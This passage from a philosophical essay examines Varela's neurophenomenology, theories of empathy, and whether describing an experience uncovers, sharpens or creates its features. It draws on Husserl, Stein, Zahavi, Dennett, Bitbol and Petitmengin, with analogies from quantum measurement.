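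People can feel convinced and still be wrong. Varela saw that researchers who stopped at intuition would have only "private ascertainment", so they have to describe what they found, in words or perhaps in a sketch or formula that others can use. He calls these descriptions invariants because they record what stays the same while the experience varies. He also claims that describing an experience shapes it.

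Lastly, all this takes training, which Varela compares to learning an instrument or a language. He finds it odd that people have done so little to develop the ability, as if they had a sense of rhythm but had never taught dancing. Without practice, the suspension lasts only a moment before habit takes over again.

"Private ascertainment" is private in a mild sense. A researcher who never describes her findings is like a chemist who never publishes: nobody else knows the result, but she could tell them. Once she describes her findings, they are no longer private in this sense. Her experience is still private in the ownership sense, and whether it is still private in the knowledge sense depends on how much of it the description captures.

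### What the triangle shows

Varela uses an analogy from the astrophysicist Piet Hut and the psychologist Roger Shepard to explain why we might expect different people's descriptions of experience to agree. In *Turning ‘The Hard Problem’ Upside Down & Sideways*, Hut and Shepard point out that fixing two sides of a triangle and the angle between them also fixes the third side and the other two angles. If sides of three and four metres meet at a right angle, the third side must be five metres. Space seems to be almost nothing, yet every physical triangle conforms to its structure with very high accuracy. Varela thinks that human experience, "mine as well as yours", follows structural principles in a similar way. If so, two people who carefully examine how an ache or a tune appears to them should find the same structure.

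Hut and Shepard go further in a passage that Varela does not quote. They ask why nobody worries about how the rules of space are enforced, and answer that we simply "see" that two sides and an angle determine a triangle. They ask why we can't likewise start with consciousness and say that we simply "see" different people's consciousnesses obeying common rules. Such rules would let two people differ about the size of a chair they imagine, but not about the size of a chair in front of them.

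The chair is a convenient example because two people who disagree about it can measure it. If they disagree about how an ache appears, each has their own ache, and they have no instrument for comparing the two. They may still turn out to agree, but someone has to find that out, and an appeal to what we simply see can't establish it.

A deeper limit is that experiences with the same structure may still differ in quality. The brother whose colours are inverted would describe the same invariants as his sister, and their descriptions could agree in every detail while strawberries looked different to them. Frege had used a triangle to make the opposite point, citing Pythagoras's theorem as something people share, unlike their private impressions. But his view is closer to Varela's than it looks, because Varela expects people to share structure, and Frege never doubted that sentences could express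 structure.

### Felt duration and neurons firing in step

Varela wanted descriptions of experience to rest on more than agreement among the people who give them. His "working hypothesis" was that accounts of the structure of experience and the corresponding accounts in cognitive science should constrain each other, with equal status. His most developed example of this rule of mutual constraints is the experience of the present.

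When people hear a tune, each note comes with the previous one somehow still present and the next already expected. Husserl described the present as having three parts, including one that retains the immediate past and one that anticipates the immediate future, and William James had written of a "specious present" with some duration. Varela regards this structure as an invariant and says it cannot fit the usual picture of time in physics, a line of points in which the present has no length.

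Varela cites evidence that a neural event needs some minimum time to form before it can accompany a perception or a thought. He explains this minimum by the time that groups of neurons in distant parts of the brain need to start firing in synchrony, particularly in the fast rhythm known as the gamma band.

The neuroscience then gives a reason why the present feels extended in time, and the description connects synchrony to experience, which a recording alone could not do. Varela therefore argues that anyone who proposes that gamma synchrony integrates activity across the brain should have to pass the usual laboratory tests and also show that the proposal makes sense of how people describe duration. He exempts findings too remote from experience, such as how neurotransmitters diffuse.

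He contrasts this with the biologist Francis Crick's excitement about Logothetis's monkey experiments, in which single neurons changed their firing when the animal's perception switched. Varela objects that such reasoning goes from "this neural event looks like that experience" to "this neural event explains that experience". It doesn't explain how those neurons relate to the rest of the brain, or what makes their activity an experience at all.

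His own example is open to some of the same criticism. The felt present has width and neural integration takes time, and so far this is only a resemblance. For one side to constrain the other, a description would have to rule out some account of synchrony, or a measurement would have to send people back to correct a description. Varela gives no clear case of either in 1996, and he says himself that his examples prove nothing. (He and his colleagues reported an experiment designed to supply such a case in 2002.)

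Readers have also disagreed about what theory of consciousness the hypothesis implies. *Neurophenomenology, an Ongoing Practice of/in Consciousness* (2012) notes that they have called Varela an idealist, a dualist and an identity theorist, among other things, and rejects all these labels, arguing that he offered a remedy, not a theory. Varela denied that he was identifying experiences with brain processes. He said only that researchers should establish the links between the two by examining experience properly, instead of assuming them in advance.

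Mutual constraints matter to the dispute over privacy because anyone can inspect a brain recording. Few defenders of privacy think experience is so private that no recording could count for or against a description of it. Chalmers thinks each person alone has direct access to her experience, but he also expects its structure to match the structure of what she can notice and report. Varela called this "quite correct" but "fatally incomplete", because Chalmers had no method for finding out what the structure of experience is.

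### Scientists have experiences too

When a physicist reads a dial, her experience of seeing it is as much her own as a toothache would be. If a colleague looks and writes down the same number, they call the reading objective. Max Velmans generalizes from cases like this in *Intersubjective Science* (1999). He argues that all observed phenomena are in a sense private to an observer, although the public has access to some events, and that an observation is objective when different observers agree on it. According to *Welcome to my world*, a review by the psychologist Susan Blackmore, he then argues that people's descriptions of their inner states can be objective in this sense too.

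Velmans reaches much the same conclusion as Varela about first-person and third-person work, and he does it by calling every observation private. This is good evidence that the claim about scientists is compatible with privacy. Someone who thinks experience is private can consistently say that physics also starts from private experiences.

The comparison leaves out a difference in how disagreements can be settled. Two physicists who read different numbers can look at the dial again. If the brother says that toothache throbs and his sister says that hers doesn't, one of them may have described it badly, or they may have had different toothaches. Varela is right that a first-person study can be careful and a third-person study sloppy, but that doesn't show that both have equally good ways to find mistakes.

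Three years later, Varela and the philosopher Jonathan Shear edited *The View from Within* (1999), a collection on first-person approaches to consciousness. They argued in their introduction that studying subjective phenomena does not mean studying purely private ones. Subjective experience, in their view, is open to intersubjective validation, meaning that other people who use the same method can check a description of it, provided that researchers have a suitable method. Blackmore reports their closing suggestion that a strict division between experience and the objective world may mislead researchers, much as a strict boundary between living and dead matter once did. Biologists gave up that boundary as they learned in detail how living things work. Varela and Shear asked readers to expect a similar change in the study of experience, though most of the detailed work had not yet been done.

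### Did phenomenologists ever agree on a method?

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett grouped phenomenology with Impressionism in the arts and the introspectionist psychology of Wilhelm Wundt and Edward Titchener, as attempts to observe the bare facts of consciousness without interpretation. He concluded that phenomenology had "failed to find a single settled method that everyone could agree upon". By Varela's count, Dennett gave the matter fifteen lines in a book of 550 pages.

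He replied that not everyone agrees on Darwinism either, and it is still a remarkably useful research programme. This is weaker than it sounds, because Dennett was complaining about the lack of an agreed method, without which people with different theories can't settle anything. Darwinism is a theory, and biologists who quarrel over parts of it mostly agree on how to date a fossil or count offspring.

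Varela's account of why introspectionism collapsed offers a better reply. The early laboratories told people what to look for and which distinctions to make, so their reports increasingly reflected the theory of whoever ran the laboratory. When researchers disagreed about whether people use visual images to solve problems, the reports could not settle the dispute, and it became an argument about authority. Varela says that suspending one's beliefs has the opposite effect, because it sets aside what a person thinks they ought to find.

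That may be right, but trainers have expectations too. A student who learns from a phenomenologist to suspend her beliefs also learns what a successful suspension is supposed to be like. To find out whether the remedy works, researchers would need to compare descriptions from people who trained separately, and Varela had no such comparison. He admitted that the published guidance on how to perform the reduction was thin, and called this a "gaping hole". He also said that phenomenology, unlike introspectionism, had an uninterrupted history, but conceded that Western science and culture almost entirely lacked a sustained tradition of actually examining experience. In effect, he granted much of Dennett's point about the past, but he argued that the gap was a practical one, which people could fill by working at it.

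Varela and Dennett agreed, more than either said, that research on experience should not rely on trust. The linguist Ray Jackendoff had hoped that researchers could settle disagreements about experience "in an atmosphere of mutual trust". Varela answered "Mutual trust indeed!" and asked for a strict method. Dennett described his own refusal to judge whether reports are true as the third-person parallel of Husserl's suspension of belief. The parallel is real, but a different person suspends judgement in each method, and one laboratory could use both. In Dennett's method the investigator withholds judgement about what the subject says, while in Varela's the subject withholds judgement about her own experience before she says anything.

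### Seeing a cup that others could see

Varela gives only a sentence and a footnote to the claim that no subject is isolated. He credits the phenomenologists with discovering that anyone who studies the structure of experience comes to see how closely that structure ties them to other people, in what he calls an "empathic mesh". The footnote adds the primatologist Frans de Waal's evidence that young monkeys can put themselves in the place of another individual, even an unrelated one. The philosopher Evan Thompson, who had written *The Embodied Mind* with Varela and Eleanor Rosch, later defended the claim much more fully. In *Empathy and Consciousness* (Thompson 2001), one of his arguments, about ordinary objects, comes from Husserl by way of the philosopher Dan Zahavi.

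A person who looks at a cup sees only the side facing her, yet she experiences a whole cup whose far side is there now. Thompson concludes that she experiences the far side as what another person could see from over there, because two other explanations fail. If the far side were only a side she saw earlier or will see when she turns the cup, the cup would be a series of views at different times, but she experiences the far side as present now. If it were what she would see now from across the table, a real cup would owe its unity to a fiction, since she can't be on both sides of the table at once. The other person doesn't have to exist. Husserl thought that even the last survivor of a universal plague would see things as visible to others.

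Zahavi calls this feature of perception open intersubjectivity. In *Beyond Empathy*, Zahavi (2001) argues that other people also come into experience in many ways besides face-to-face meetings, including when someone uses a tool, has an emotion or is aware of herself.

The argument works by eliminating alternatives, but it seems to overlook the possibility that the far side of the cup simply appears to be there, whether or not anyone could look at it. If the argument does succeed, it counts against Varela's "isolated subject", since a mind that sees every cup as open to other viewers does not start out alone and add other people afterwards. But we can't learn from it what any of those viewers feels. On his walk, Frege took the meadow to be there for his companion too, yet he still thought he could never compare their impressions of green.

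Thompson also cites studies in which newborns, some less than an hour old, copied an adult's facial gestures, though they had never seen their own faces. He takes this as evidence that a sense of oneself and a recognition of other people are present together from birth. Psychologists have since disputed whether newborns imitate at all. Even if they do, how a mind develops does not settle what others can know about it, since children learn language from other people and can then use it to keep secrets from them.

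### Seeing that someone is happy

To reject the view that only I can know what I feel, Varela has to hold that other people can be aware of my particular feelings. Empathy, as Husserl and his student Edith Stein understood it, is supposed to give them that awareness. Husserl and Stein used the word for the basic ability to recognise others as beings with experiences, though it now often means sharing someone's feelings or caring about them.

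A woman sees a friend come through the door beaming because he has got a job. On one account, she notices how his face moves, remembers that hers does the same when she is happy, and infers that he is happy. Zahavi's *Empathy and direct social perception* describes a different account from the German philosopher Theodor Lipps. Lipps thought that people tend inwardly to copy an expression they see, that the copying stirs up the feeling that goes with it, and that they then project this feeling onto the other person. Max Scheler, an early phenomenologist, objected that people feel the urge to copy a joyful expression only after they have recognised it as joyful, so the copying cannot explain the recognition.

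Stein developed her own account of empathy in *On the Problem of Empathy* (1916), the doctoral dissertation she wrote under Husserl. As Thompson presents it, a woman sees her friend's joy all at once, in his face, as his. She does not infer it from his features or live through it herself, and she may even be envious. Stein describes this as being led by an experience that is not one's own.

That is only the first step, though people often stop there. The woman may then be drawn into what her friend's joy is about, the job and the end of a bad year, and imagine his situation as he faces it. Afterwards she again sees the joy as his, but understands it better. She can also notice that he has noticed her looking, and so become aware of herself as he sees her.

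Scholars relate Stein's account to modern theories in different ways. Jardine (2014), in *Husserl and Stein on the Phenomenology of Empathy*, separates it sharply from both imaginative simulation and inference by analogy. *Direct perception and simulation* treats it as a "process model" that can reconcile the view that we perceive other minds with the view that we simulate them. These readings conflict less than they seem to, because the woman imagines herself in her friend's place only after she has seen that he is happy.

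If Stein is right, the woman knows something about her friend's joy without feeling it. His joy is private in the ownership sense but not in the knowledge sense. Zahavi cites Husserl to explain why these go together. If she had the same access to her friend's consciousness that he has, he would be a part of her and no longer another person to her. On this view, the joy is someone else's because her access to it differs from his, so the difference is not a defect that better access could repair.

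### Can anyone see a feeling?

Zahavi defends a modern version of this view, on which we sometimes perceive other people's feelings directly. By "directly" he means that we are aware of the feeling itself, that it is present to us, and that we don't reach it by first attending to something else. We perceive a feeling directly when we see someone writhe in pain, but not when we notice painkillers and an empty glass by the bed and conclude that he has been in pain, or when we decide that a woman must be upset because someone has torn up the letter she received.

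The philosopher Pierre Jacob, whose objections Zahavi sets out to answer, first argues that our awareness of other people's feelings must be indirect, because we often need to know the situation before we can tell an expression of disgust from one of pain. Zahavi replies that context affects all perception. A wine expert picks out flavours that a novice misses, thanks to years of practice, but still really tastes them. Likewise, a surgeon needs a lot of background knowledge to recognise a trocar, a pointed instrument for piercing the body, but still sees it.

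Jacob's more serious objection is a dilemma. If the friend's smile and bright eyes do not make up his joy, then someone who sees them has not seen the joy. If they do, then joy is nothing more than behaviour, which is behaviourism, and neither Jacob nor any phenomenologist wants that.

Zahavi tries to take a position between the two. He says that there is more to a mental state than its expression, but that the expression has psychological meaning of its own, not borrowed from a hidden state. He objects to Jacob's statement that behaviour can "betray" an emotion. The word suits a poker player whose eye twitches, but hardly a patient who screams during surgery without anaesthetic or a mother who embraces her child. Zahavi answers the objection that actors smile without joy and stoics suffer without wincing by saying that these are exceptions, and that they don't show that ordinary expressions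 are empty movements.

He also turns the objection around. If I applied "anger" to myself purely on the basis of an inner feeling, and to others purely on the basis of their behaviour, nothing would guarantee that I was ascribing the same state in both cases. This is close to Wittgenstein's account of how a child learns to talk about pain, and it is probably the best reason to think that expression is part of what words like "anger" and "pain" mean.

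The reply to the dilemma works if seeing part of something can count as seeing it, as it often does. The woman sees the cup by seeing its near side. But she can walk round the table to see the far side, while no position would let her see her friend's joy as he lives it. Zahavi accepts this, since he does not think that every aspect of another person's mind is open to perception. He admits that others can be very hard to work out, but he rejects the idea that recognising them as having minds at all requires a leap from observable behaviour to something unobservable.

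So the brother can see that his sister is in pain, and it is wrong to say that only she can know it. But he can't see in her face whether her ache feels the way his did last winter. Raleigh defined privacy by that sort of comparison, so direct perception doesn't make experience any less private in his sense.

### Empathy as a way to check reports

Varela and Shear wanted empathy to do more than reveal that someone is in pain. In a passage that Dennett quotes, they describe a mediator who helps another person explore an experience and finds "a resonant chord" in himself. The mediator keeps some critical distance, but he should know that type of experience at first hand, and the two should meet "as members of the same kind". Varela and Shear call this "a radically different style of validation".

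Dennett asks what the mediator's empathy adds to good, knowledgeable interpretation, and concludes that it adds nothing. Thompson had said that some kinds of empathy need bodies of a similar type. Dennett wonders whether this means that women cannot study the consciousness of men, slender researchers that of obese people, or people with no ear for music that of musicians. If so, outsiders should do detectably worse than insiders in experiments, but only a comparison that did not assume the answer could establish that.

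He also thinks that closeness between interviewer and subject can do harm. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was responding to cues that its questioners gave without knowing it. People can cue each other in the same way and end up sharing beliefs that fail a proper test. Suppose the interviewer feels a resonance when the coffee drinker says that the bitterness came late. He may be remembering bitterness of his own, or he may have led her to say it, and in either case the feeling would be no different from real resonance. This seems right, so resonance can suggest what to look for but can't confirm it.

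Thompson uses empathy in a different way, which Dennett's objections do not apply to. He calls it the precondition for any science of consciousness, because researchers have to recognise someone as a subject before they can study her experience. Dennett's own procedure starts with this recognition, because the experimenter treats the sounds people make as speech, not as "belches and moans", without any experiment to justify this. Dennett thinks the step is too obvious to need defending ("What else could you do?").

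## The view that describing an experience gives it new distinctions

A woman can see that her friend is happy before he speaks, but she will probably have to ask him what his happiness is like. Varela thought that describing the happiness would give it new distinctions. He makes this claim in two short passages of the 1996 paper and gives little argument for it in either.

In his account of the phenomenological reduction, Varela writes that putting a finding into words, sketches or formulae is not merely an "encoding" into a public record but an "embodiment" that "incarnates and shapes what we experience". Tapping out a message in Morse code encodes it without changing it. Varela thinks that describing an experience, by contrast, helps shape it, and that the medium matters too. Presumably, a woman who draws her toothache could end up with a slightly different ache than if she had written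 a sentence about it.

The other passage is a footnote answering the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had reviewed *The Embodied Mind* in 1993. Dreyfus objected that learning to observe experience transforms people, and so interferes with the everyday experience they set out to study. Varela replied that this would be a fair objection to anyone who claimed to expose a "deeper layer" of experience, but that he and his co-authors had not claimed to. His remark that the reduction brings forth new phenomena follows from this, since he thought nobody was in a privileged position to say which experience is the "real" one.

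That answers only part of the complaint. After months of practice, a man might come to experience heat in his face, a tight jaw and a sentence repeating in his head as separate parts of his anger. This anger is as real as the anger he used to have. But Dreyfus was asking about the untrained kind, which most people have, and we can learn about that from the man's description only if the training left much of it unchanged.

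Varela also calls his descriptions invariants, which is hard to reconcile with the view that describing an experience shapes it. If two people each shape their own experience by putting it into words, it is unclear why their descriptions should agree. He could say that people with the same training shape their experiences in the same way, but then their agreement would be evidence of similar training, and much weaker evidence about the structure of experience in general.

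Varela's wording leaves open what describing an experience does to it. If an interviewer questions a coffee drinker about one sip, the questions might uncover a difference the drinker had already felt, select part of a richer experience, make something indefinite definite, or produce a new experience. Varela says that training can "make available" previously unavailable aspects of experience, which suggests uncovering. His word "shapes" suggests making something definite, and "bring forth" suggests producing a new experience. He probably saw no need to choose, since he describes experience as "open-ended and pliable".

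Varela does rule out the extreme view that experience has no content until someone describes it. People looking at certain drawings see the edge of a shape where the paper is blank. Varela thinks research on such illusions supports an old phenomenological distinction between how something looks and what a person judges it to be. He contrasts this with Dennett's view, which he describes as treating consciousness as "all tell and no show". On Varela's view, a viewer sees the edge before she describes it, even if her description then adds to what she saw.

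### Drawing a distinction

Varela had been working on a related idea in mathematics since the 1970s. In *Laws of Form* (1969), the English mathematician George Spencer-Brown asked readers to draw a distinction. Drawing a circle on a blank sheet of paper, for example, creates an inside and an outside at the same moment. Spencer-Brown built a calculus on this act. It has two states, marked and unmarked, and an operation of crossing the boundary, which turns each state into the other. Crossing twice restores the original state.

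In *A Calculus for Self-Reference* (1975), Varela extended the calculus to expressions that contain themselves. An example is f in the equation f = ⟨f⟩, where ⟨f⟩ is the state reached by crossing from f. Crossing turns a marked state into an unmarked one and vice versa, so neither state satisfies the equation. Similarly, x² = −1 has no solution among the real numbers, and mathematicians solved it by adding a new number. Varela added a third state, which belongs to forms that indicate themselves.

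The sentence "This sentence is false" behaves in the same way, because if it is true it is false, and if it is false it is true. In *The Creative Circle*, Varela (1984) argues that this feels paradoxical because people assume that what they say about a thing should not "enter into the constitution" of it. He suggests dropping this assumption and treating the circle as the way the sentence specifies its meaning. He then applies this to experience, arguing that anyone who tries to trace a perception or an idea back to its source finds only a perception of a perception, or a "description of a description", without reaching a starting point.

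Varela denies that this lets people make up whatever reality they like. That would make the mind the starting point, and he thinks neither the mind nor the outside world is one. His biology provides a better model. A living cell's chemistry makes the membrane that holds that chemistry together. The membrane exists only because of what the cell does, but the cell could not have put it just anywhere.

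Varela had developed this account of the cell with the biologist Humberto Maturana, his teacher in Chile. According to *Distinguishing the Observer*, an essay interpreting Maturana's thought, once we give up objectivity the only possible realities are those "brought forth by an observer's operations of distinction". Varela also uses the verb "bring forth" in his reply to Dreyfus. The act of distinction is therefore a plausible link between his early mathematics and his late phenomenology, which otherwise seem largely unrelated. In Spencer-Brown's calculus, a distinction is something a person does, and there is no difference until somebody does it, whereas in ordinary usage a distinction is a difference that people may notice or miss.

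Varela's mathematics is of little help with the sip of coffee. Unlike the liar's sentence, which is about itself, the drinker's sentence is about a sip she took ten minutes ago. The sip helped bring about the sentence, but the sentence did not bring about the sip, so there is no circle. The mathematics is a fairer picture of what can happen when people describe an experience that is still going on. If the sister calls her toothache "throbbing" while it hurts, the word may direct her attention to the rhythm, the ache may then feel more rhythmic, and "throbbing" will fit it better than before.

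The idea of drawing a distinction can also support the view, opposed to Varela's, that reports distort experience. *Signs Becoming Signs* quotes Spencer-Brown's remark that a world which has separated subject from object has made itself "distinct from, and therefore false to, itself".

### Finding the words

The French phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty reached a similar conclusion in *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945). He argued against the view that speakers first have a complete thought and then put it into words. He asked why a thought that was already complete would need expressing at all, why even a familiar object seems indefinite until we recall its name, and why writers begin books without knowing quite what they will put in them. He concluded that speech completes a thought rather than translating it. He meant speech that says something for the first time, as when someone declares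 their love. Most talk reuses existing phrases, and the drinker's "bitter" was probably one of these.

This supports the view that words make definite what had been indefinite. But the argument is about thoughts, and a taste is not obviously like a thought. People can taste coffee without any words or symbols, whereas it is hard to say what a thought about tax reform would be without them. Varela also quotes Merleau-Ponty's remark that the world we experience precedes knowledge, and that science relates to that world as geography relates to a forest or river we already knew. A map leaves out most of the forest, so this comparison fits selection much better than creation.

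Eugene Gendlin, an American philosopher and psychotherapist, used the term "felt sense" for the bodily feeling of a whole situation that comes just before words. The feeling is vague, but only something quite specific will satisfy it. One of his examples is a poet stuck in the middle of a poem. She rereads her lines and feels what the next one must do. She rejects several lines, including some good ones, before she finds one that is right and no longer feels stuck. Gendlin says that such words carry the felt sense forward, because their arrival changes the feeling in the way it required.

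In another example, a traveller sets off with the uneasy feeling that he has forgotten something. He thinks of a party he should have cancelled, but the unease stays. Then he remembers the snapshots he had meant to bring for a friend, and it goes. His case and the poet's feel alike but support different readings. The snapshots were at home all along, so the traveller's words uncovered something, and he could check by opening his suitcase. Nobody had written the poet's line before she thought of it, so her words made something definite, and she has no similar way to check them. Both go by a feeling of relief, which can mislead, since a plausible but false explanation of one's unease may be very comforting.

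The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor defended this view about emotions, notably in his essay *Self-Interpreting Animals*. To feel ashamed, a person has to see something about themselves as shameful, so their understanding of the situation is part of the emotion. A woman might feel guilty for years about leaving her parents' farm, then come to think, while talking to a friend, that she did not owe it to them to stay and that what she has been calling guilt is largely resentment at their demands. If she really accepts this, she will no longer feel quite the same. Taylor held that putting a feeling into words in this way partly makes the feeling what it is. He also held that such descriptions can be wrong, because people deceive themselves about their feelings.

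Here the description may both make a confused feeling definite and produce a different feeling in the future. The argument works well for emotions because the woman's view of her situation is part of her guilt. Such a view is a much smaller part of a toothache, though the same ache may trouble someone more if she thinks an abscess is causing it. It seems to be hardly any part of the taste of coffee, so Taylor's argument gives little support to the claim that the drinker's words became part of how the sip tasted.

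Merleau-Ponty, Gendlin and Taylor all allow that people can choose the wrong words, and none of them thinks that description creates distinctions out of nothing. In Gendlin's example, a poet rejects line after line, so something already limited which line would be right before the poet found it.

### Distortion compared with what?

*On the possibility and reality of introspection* (Bitbol and Petitmengin, 2013) gives the most developed defence of something like Varela's view. Michel Bitbol is a philosopher of physics, and Claire Petitmengin practises the elicitation interview, now better known as the micro-phenomenological interview, in which the interviewer guides a person to relive one specific moment and describe it in fine detail. Their defence centres on the objection that people who examine their own experience inevitably distort it. David Hume thought that reflecting on the mind's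 operations would disturb them. Others say that memory rewrites the past, or that people describe themselves using borrowed theories and in words that alter what they felt.

Bitbol and Petitmengin argue that saying a report distorts an experience assumes that the experience had a form of its own before anyone observed or described it. We can tell that a curved mirror distorts a face because we can look at the face without the mirror. To check a report in the same way, somebody would have to reach the experience by another route. The interviewer can't do this, and neither can the drinker, because comparing her report with the sip is itself a new experience, in which the earlier one is "merged and recast".

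Bitbol and Petitmengin find a version of this argument in Husserl, who used it in 1913 against those who doubted that reflection could capture experience faithfully. He argued that these doubters must already know what experience is like before reflection. If people can know this only by reflecting, the doubters contradict themselves, and if there is some other way, they should say what it is. Bitbol and Petitmengin conclude that talk of an experience in itself, which reporting then spoils, is "wild speculation". Like the psychologist Benny Shanon, they hold that introspection is about the reflective experience a person has while examining herself, not another experience hidden behind it.

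Critics who are sure that reports distort experience need an answer to this argument, but it does just as much damage to the claim that description adds distinctions. If the sip gained a late bitterness when the drinker described it, then it lacked one before, and nobody can check that either. If we can't justifiably say that her report distorted the experience, we also can't say that it enriched the experience or left it unchanged. Someone who accepts the argument can still say that reflective experiences have distinctions of their own, which is true but much less interesting than what Varela claimed.

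### The analogy with measurement in physics

Bitbol and Petitmengin want us to think of an interview as Niels Bohr came to think of measurement in quantum mechanics. In the theory's early years, physicists often said that measuring a particle disturbs it. For example, light strong enough to show where an electron is will also knock it off course. This suggests that the electron had a definite position and speed until the apparatus interfered. Because quantum mechanics does not assign both values at once, it then looks incomplete, which encourages the search for "hidden variables" to fill the gap. Bohr soon dropped the idea of disturbance. In his view the experimental arrangement helps to define the phenomenon, so there is no undisturbed phenomenon for the apparatus to disturb.

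They also borrow from physics a way of getting general results from events that nobody can repeat exactly. Physicists gave up describing what each particle is doing and looked for stable patterns in the statistics of many measurements. Interviewers can likewise collect many descriptions, with as little interpretation as possible, and look for structures that different people share. Shanon observed that once a collection is large enough, new reports stop adding new types.

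Bohr himself had compared physics with psychology, inspired partly by the Danish philosopher Harald Høffding. Høffding saw that someone who observes her own mind seems to need a second observer to watch the first, then a third, and so on without end. The idea therefore went from psychology into physics before Bitbol and Petitmengin brought it back, so we should not be too impressed that the two cases look alike.

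Physicists also have a much stronger argument against values that exist before measurement than the fact that nobody can compare them with the results. In 1964 John Bell showed that such values would have consequences that experiments could test. In a later version of his argument, a source sends out pairs of particles to two distant laboratories. Each laboratory chooses between two measurements, and every measurement gives either +1 or −1. Suppose that each pair sets out with all four answers already fixed, A and A′ for one laboratory, B and B′ for the other. Then consider, for each pair, the quantity

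A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′).

B and B′ are either equal or opposite, so one bracket is 0 and the other is 2 or −2. The whole quantity is therefore 2 or −2, and its average over many pairs cannot exceed 2. Quantum mechanics predicts averages up to about 2.83, and experimenters have repeatedly found values above 2. So the answers were not all fixed in advance, unless one laboratory's choice can affect the other's result. The physicist David Bohm devised a theory that uses this exception, in which particles always have definite positions but distant particles can influence each other instantly.

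Nobody has an argument of this kind about the sip of coffee. It would have to assume that the bitterness was already either late or not late when the drinker swallowed, and derive a prediction that turns out false. Without such an argument, we know only that nobody can compare the report with the sip, which does not settle whether the sip had the feature.

Something can be definite even if nobody can check it. No one will ever know how many hairs Julius Caesar had on his head when he crossed the Rubicon, but there was a number. If you imagine a tiger, though, it may have no definite number of stripes, and if someone makes you give a number, you will be adding a detail. The drinker's experience of the sip may be definite in some respects, like Caesar's hair, and indefinite in others, like the tiger's stripes. We can't tell which respects are definite from the fact that we can't check them,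 because we can't check the indefinite ones either.

Bitbol and Petitmengin in effect extend Raleigh's argument about the likeness of two people's feelings to one person at two times. They draw on Immanuel Kant, who defined an object of knowledge by the operations through which people know it rather than by its match with something beyond all knowledge. Researchers may adopt such a definition if it helps their work, and they would then stop talking about the sip as it was in itself. But the definition is no evidence that the sip lacked a character of its own.

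### Performative coherence as a test

If researchers can't ask whether a report matches the original experience, they need another way to tell good reports from bad ones. Petitmengin and Bitbol had already offered a "renewed definition" of the truth of such descriptions in *The validity of first-person descriptions as authenticity and coherence* (2009). In the 2013 paper they call their test performative coherence. They say laboratory scientists develop procedures that work reliably, rather than checking whether a theory matches reality. Other laboratories adopt these procedures, and the procedures come to support one another. They think a first-person report should be judged in the same way, by how well it fits in with what people do around it.

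We can look for this fit in several places. The drinker's report should be coherent and agree with her own assessment of it. It should also hold up in dialogue with the interviewer, who attends to her posture and the rhythm of her speech. Bitbol and Petitmengin say that these signs indicate whether she is really in contact with the moment she describes, though an interviewer can interpret them only because he knows from his own experience what accompanies them. Her report should also fit with other evidence, such as recordings of her brain activity.

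Coherence within a report is weak evidence, since a good novelist can make an invented experience coherent. Agreement between two people is stronger evidence, but an interviewer and a willing subject may settle together on a story that neither would have told alone. Bitbol and Petitmengin admit that even a wider consensus could come partly from shared theory. Wanting to agree is less likely to make brain recordings match a report, so a match with them should count most, provided that researchers did not use the same reports to decide how to interpret the recordings.

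Bitbol and Petitmengin still rely on the idea that a report can correspond to an experience. In the introspectionists' dispute about images, the Würzburg psychologists reported thoughts without images, while Titchener's laboratory at Cornell always found images or bodily sensations. Bitbol and Petitmengin think that both groups had encountered the same vague and elusive processes and interpreted them differently, and that Gendlin's "felt meanings" would have been a "more faithful description". This must mean more faithful to those processes. They also say that coherence can raise the probability that a report corresponds to the experience. They cite an experiment on choosing between faces in which an elicitation interview raised the match between the choice and the later report from about 30 to about 80 per cent. The experimenters could measure this because they had a record of which face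 each person chose, but there is no such record of a taste.

*Micro-Phenomenology as Experientially Based Access to Consciousness* (Tewes, 2023) argues that interviewers should admit they want reports to correspond to experiences. Otherwise they cannot distinguish a report that draws on an experience from one that the person has unknowingly made up, and Dennett would be right that their transcripts describe only fictional worlds. Tewes notes that Petitmengin and Bitbol end some interviews by asking whether the person feels that the report conforms to the experience, whether it is complete, and how she knows. These would be strange questions if there were nothing for the report to conform to. On his account, coherence is evidence of correspondence, which seems a better way to put it.

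He also compares past experiences with protons and neutrons, which nobody sees directly but physicists accept because of their effects. The comparison is fair as long as the experience explains something. If the drinker firmly rejects "sudden", hesitates over "sharp" and settles on "late" however the interviewer words the question, a simple explanation is that the bitterness did come late. Another is that she formed a memory of it soon afterwards and has been consulting that memory ever since. Physicists can devise experiments to separate rival explanations of a track in a detector, but it is much less clear how to separate these two.

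Tewes also disagrees with Gerhard Benetka and Thomas Slunecko, who hold that an interview is about how putting an experience into words modifies and enriches it, not about the experience itself. He replies that both can be studied, and that successful articulation unfolds deeper layers of the experience. He is right that the original experience can still be studied even if describing it enriches it. But by saying "unfolds" he assumes that the layers were there before the description, and Benetka and Slunecko have no reason to grant him that.

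### What a second interview could improve

Many ethnographers say that interviewers generate data rather than simply collect them. The psychologist Steinar Kvale contrasted the interviewer as a miner, who digs up nuggets already in the ground, with the interviewer as a traveller, who talks to people along the way and comes home with a story. One could extend this idea to experience and say that the interview generates the experience it describes. That view is attractive partly because it seems to remove doubts about memory, since nobody can misremember an experience that begins during the interview.

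The view that each interview generates its own experience has trouble accounting for repeated interviews. Suppose an interviewer asks a violinist what the slow movement of last week's concert was like for him, and asks again a month later. On this view there are two experiences, each with its own description, and neither description could be better than the other because they share no original experience to be judged against. Yet interviewers and the people they interview do judge some descriptions to be better than others. The violinist may well say at the second meeting that he put it badly the first time. The view also implies that he has told the interviewer about two conversations, when she wanted to know about the concert.

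A better description cannot just be a richer or more coherent one. If it were, a violinist who fluently invents detail would do better than one who struggles to find a few accurate words, and no interviewer wants that result. This objection seems decisive against the view that interviews do nothing but produce the experiences they describe. It does not count against the milder claim that they both recover and produce something.

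Some researchers who defend phenomenological interviews have proposed a compromise along those lines. One part of an experience is settled when the person lives through it, and another part when the person recalls and describes it with the interviewer. During the slow movement the violinist may have had a vague sense that he was no longer quite steering the music. A month later, with the help of a question and a movement of his hand, he finds that it was like being carried by the other players. On the compromise view, the earlier experience was underdetermined, and he has given it a more definite form by describing it, without distorting it or making it up. His second account can be better than his first because both must fit what was already settled at the concert.

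On this reading of the coffee case, one of four, questions make definite what had been indefinite. Researchers could look for evidence of this by having several interviewers question the violinist separately. He should give them all the same answers about whatever was settled at the time, and may give different but equally good answers about the rest. But his answers could also vary because he had forgotten details, or agree because he remembered what he told an earlier interviewer.

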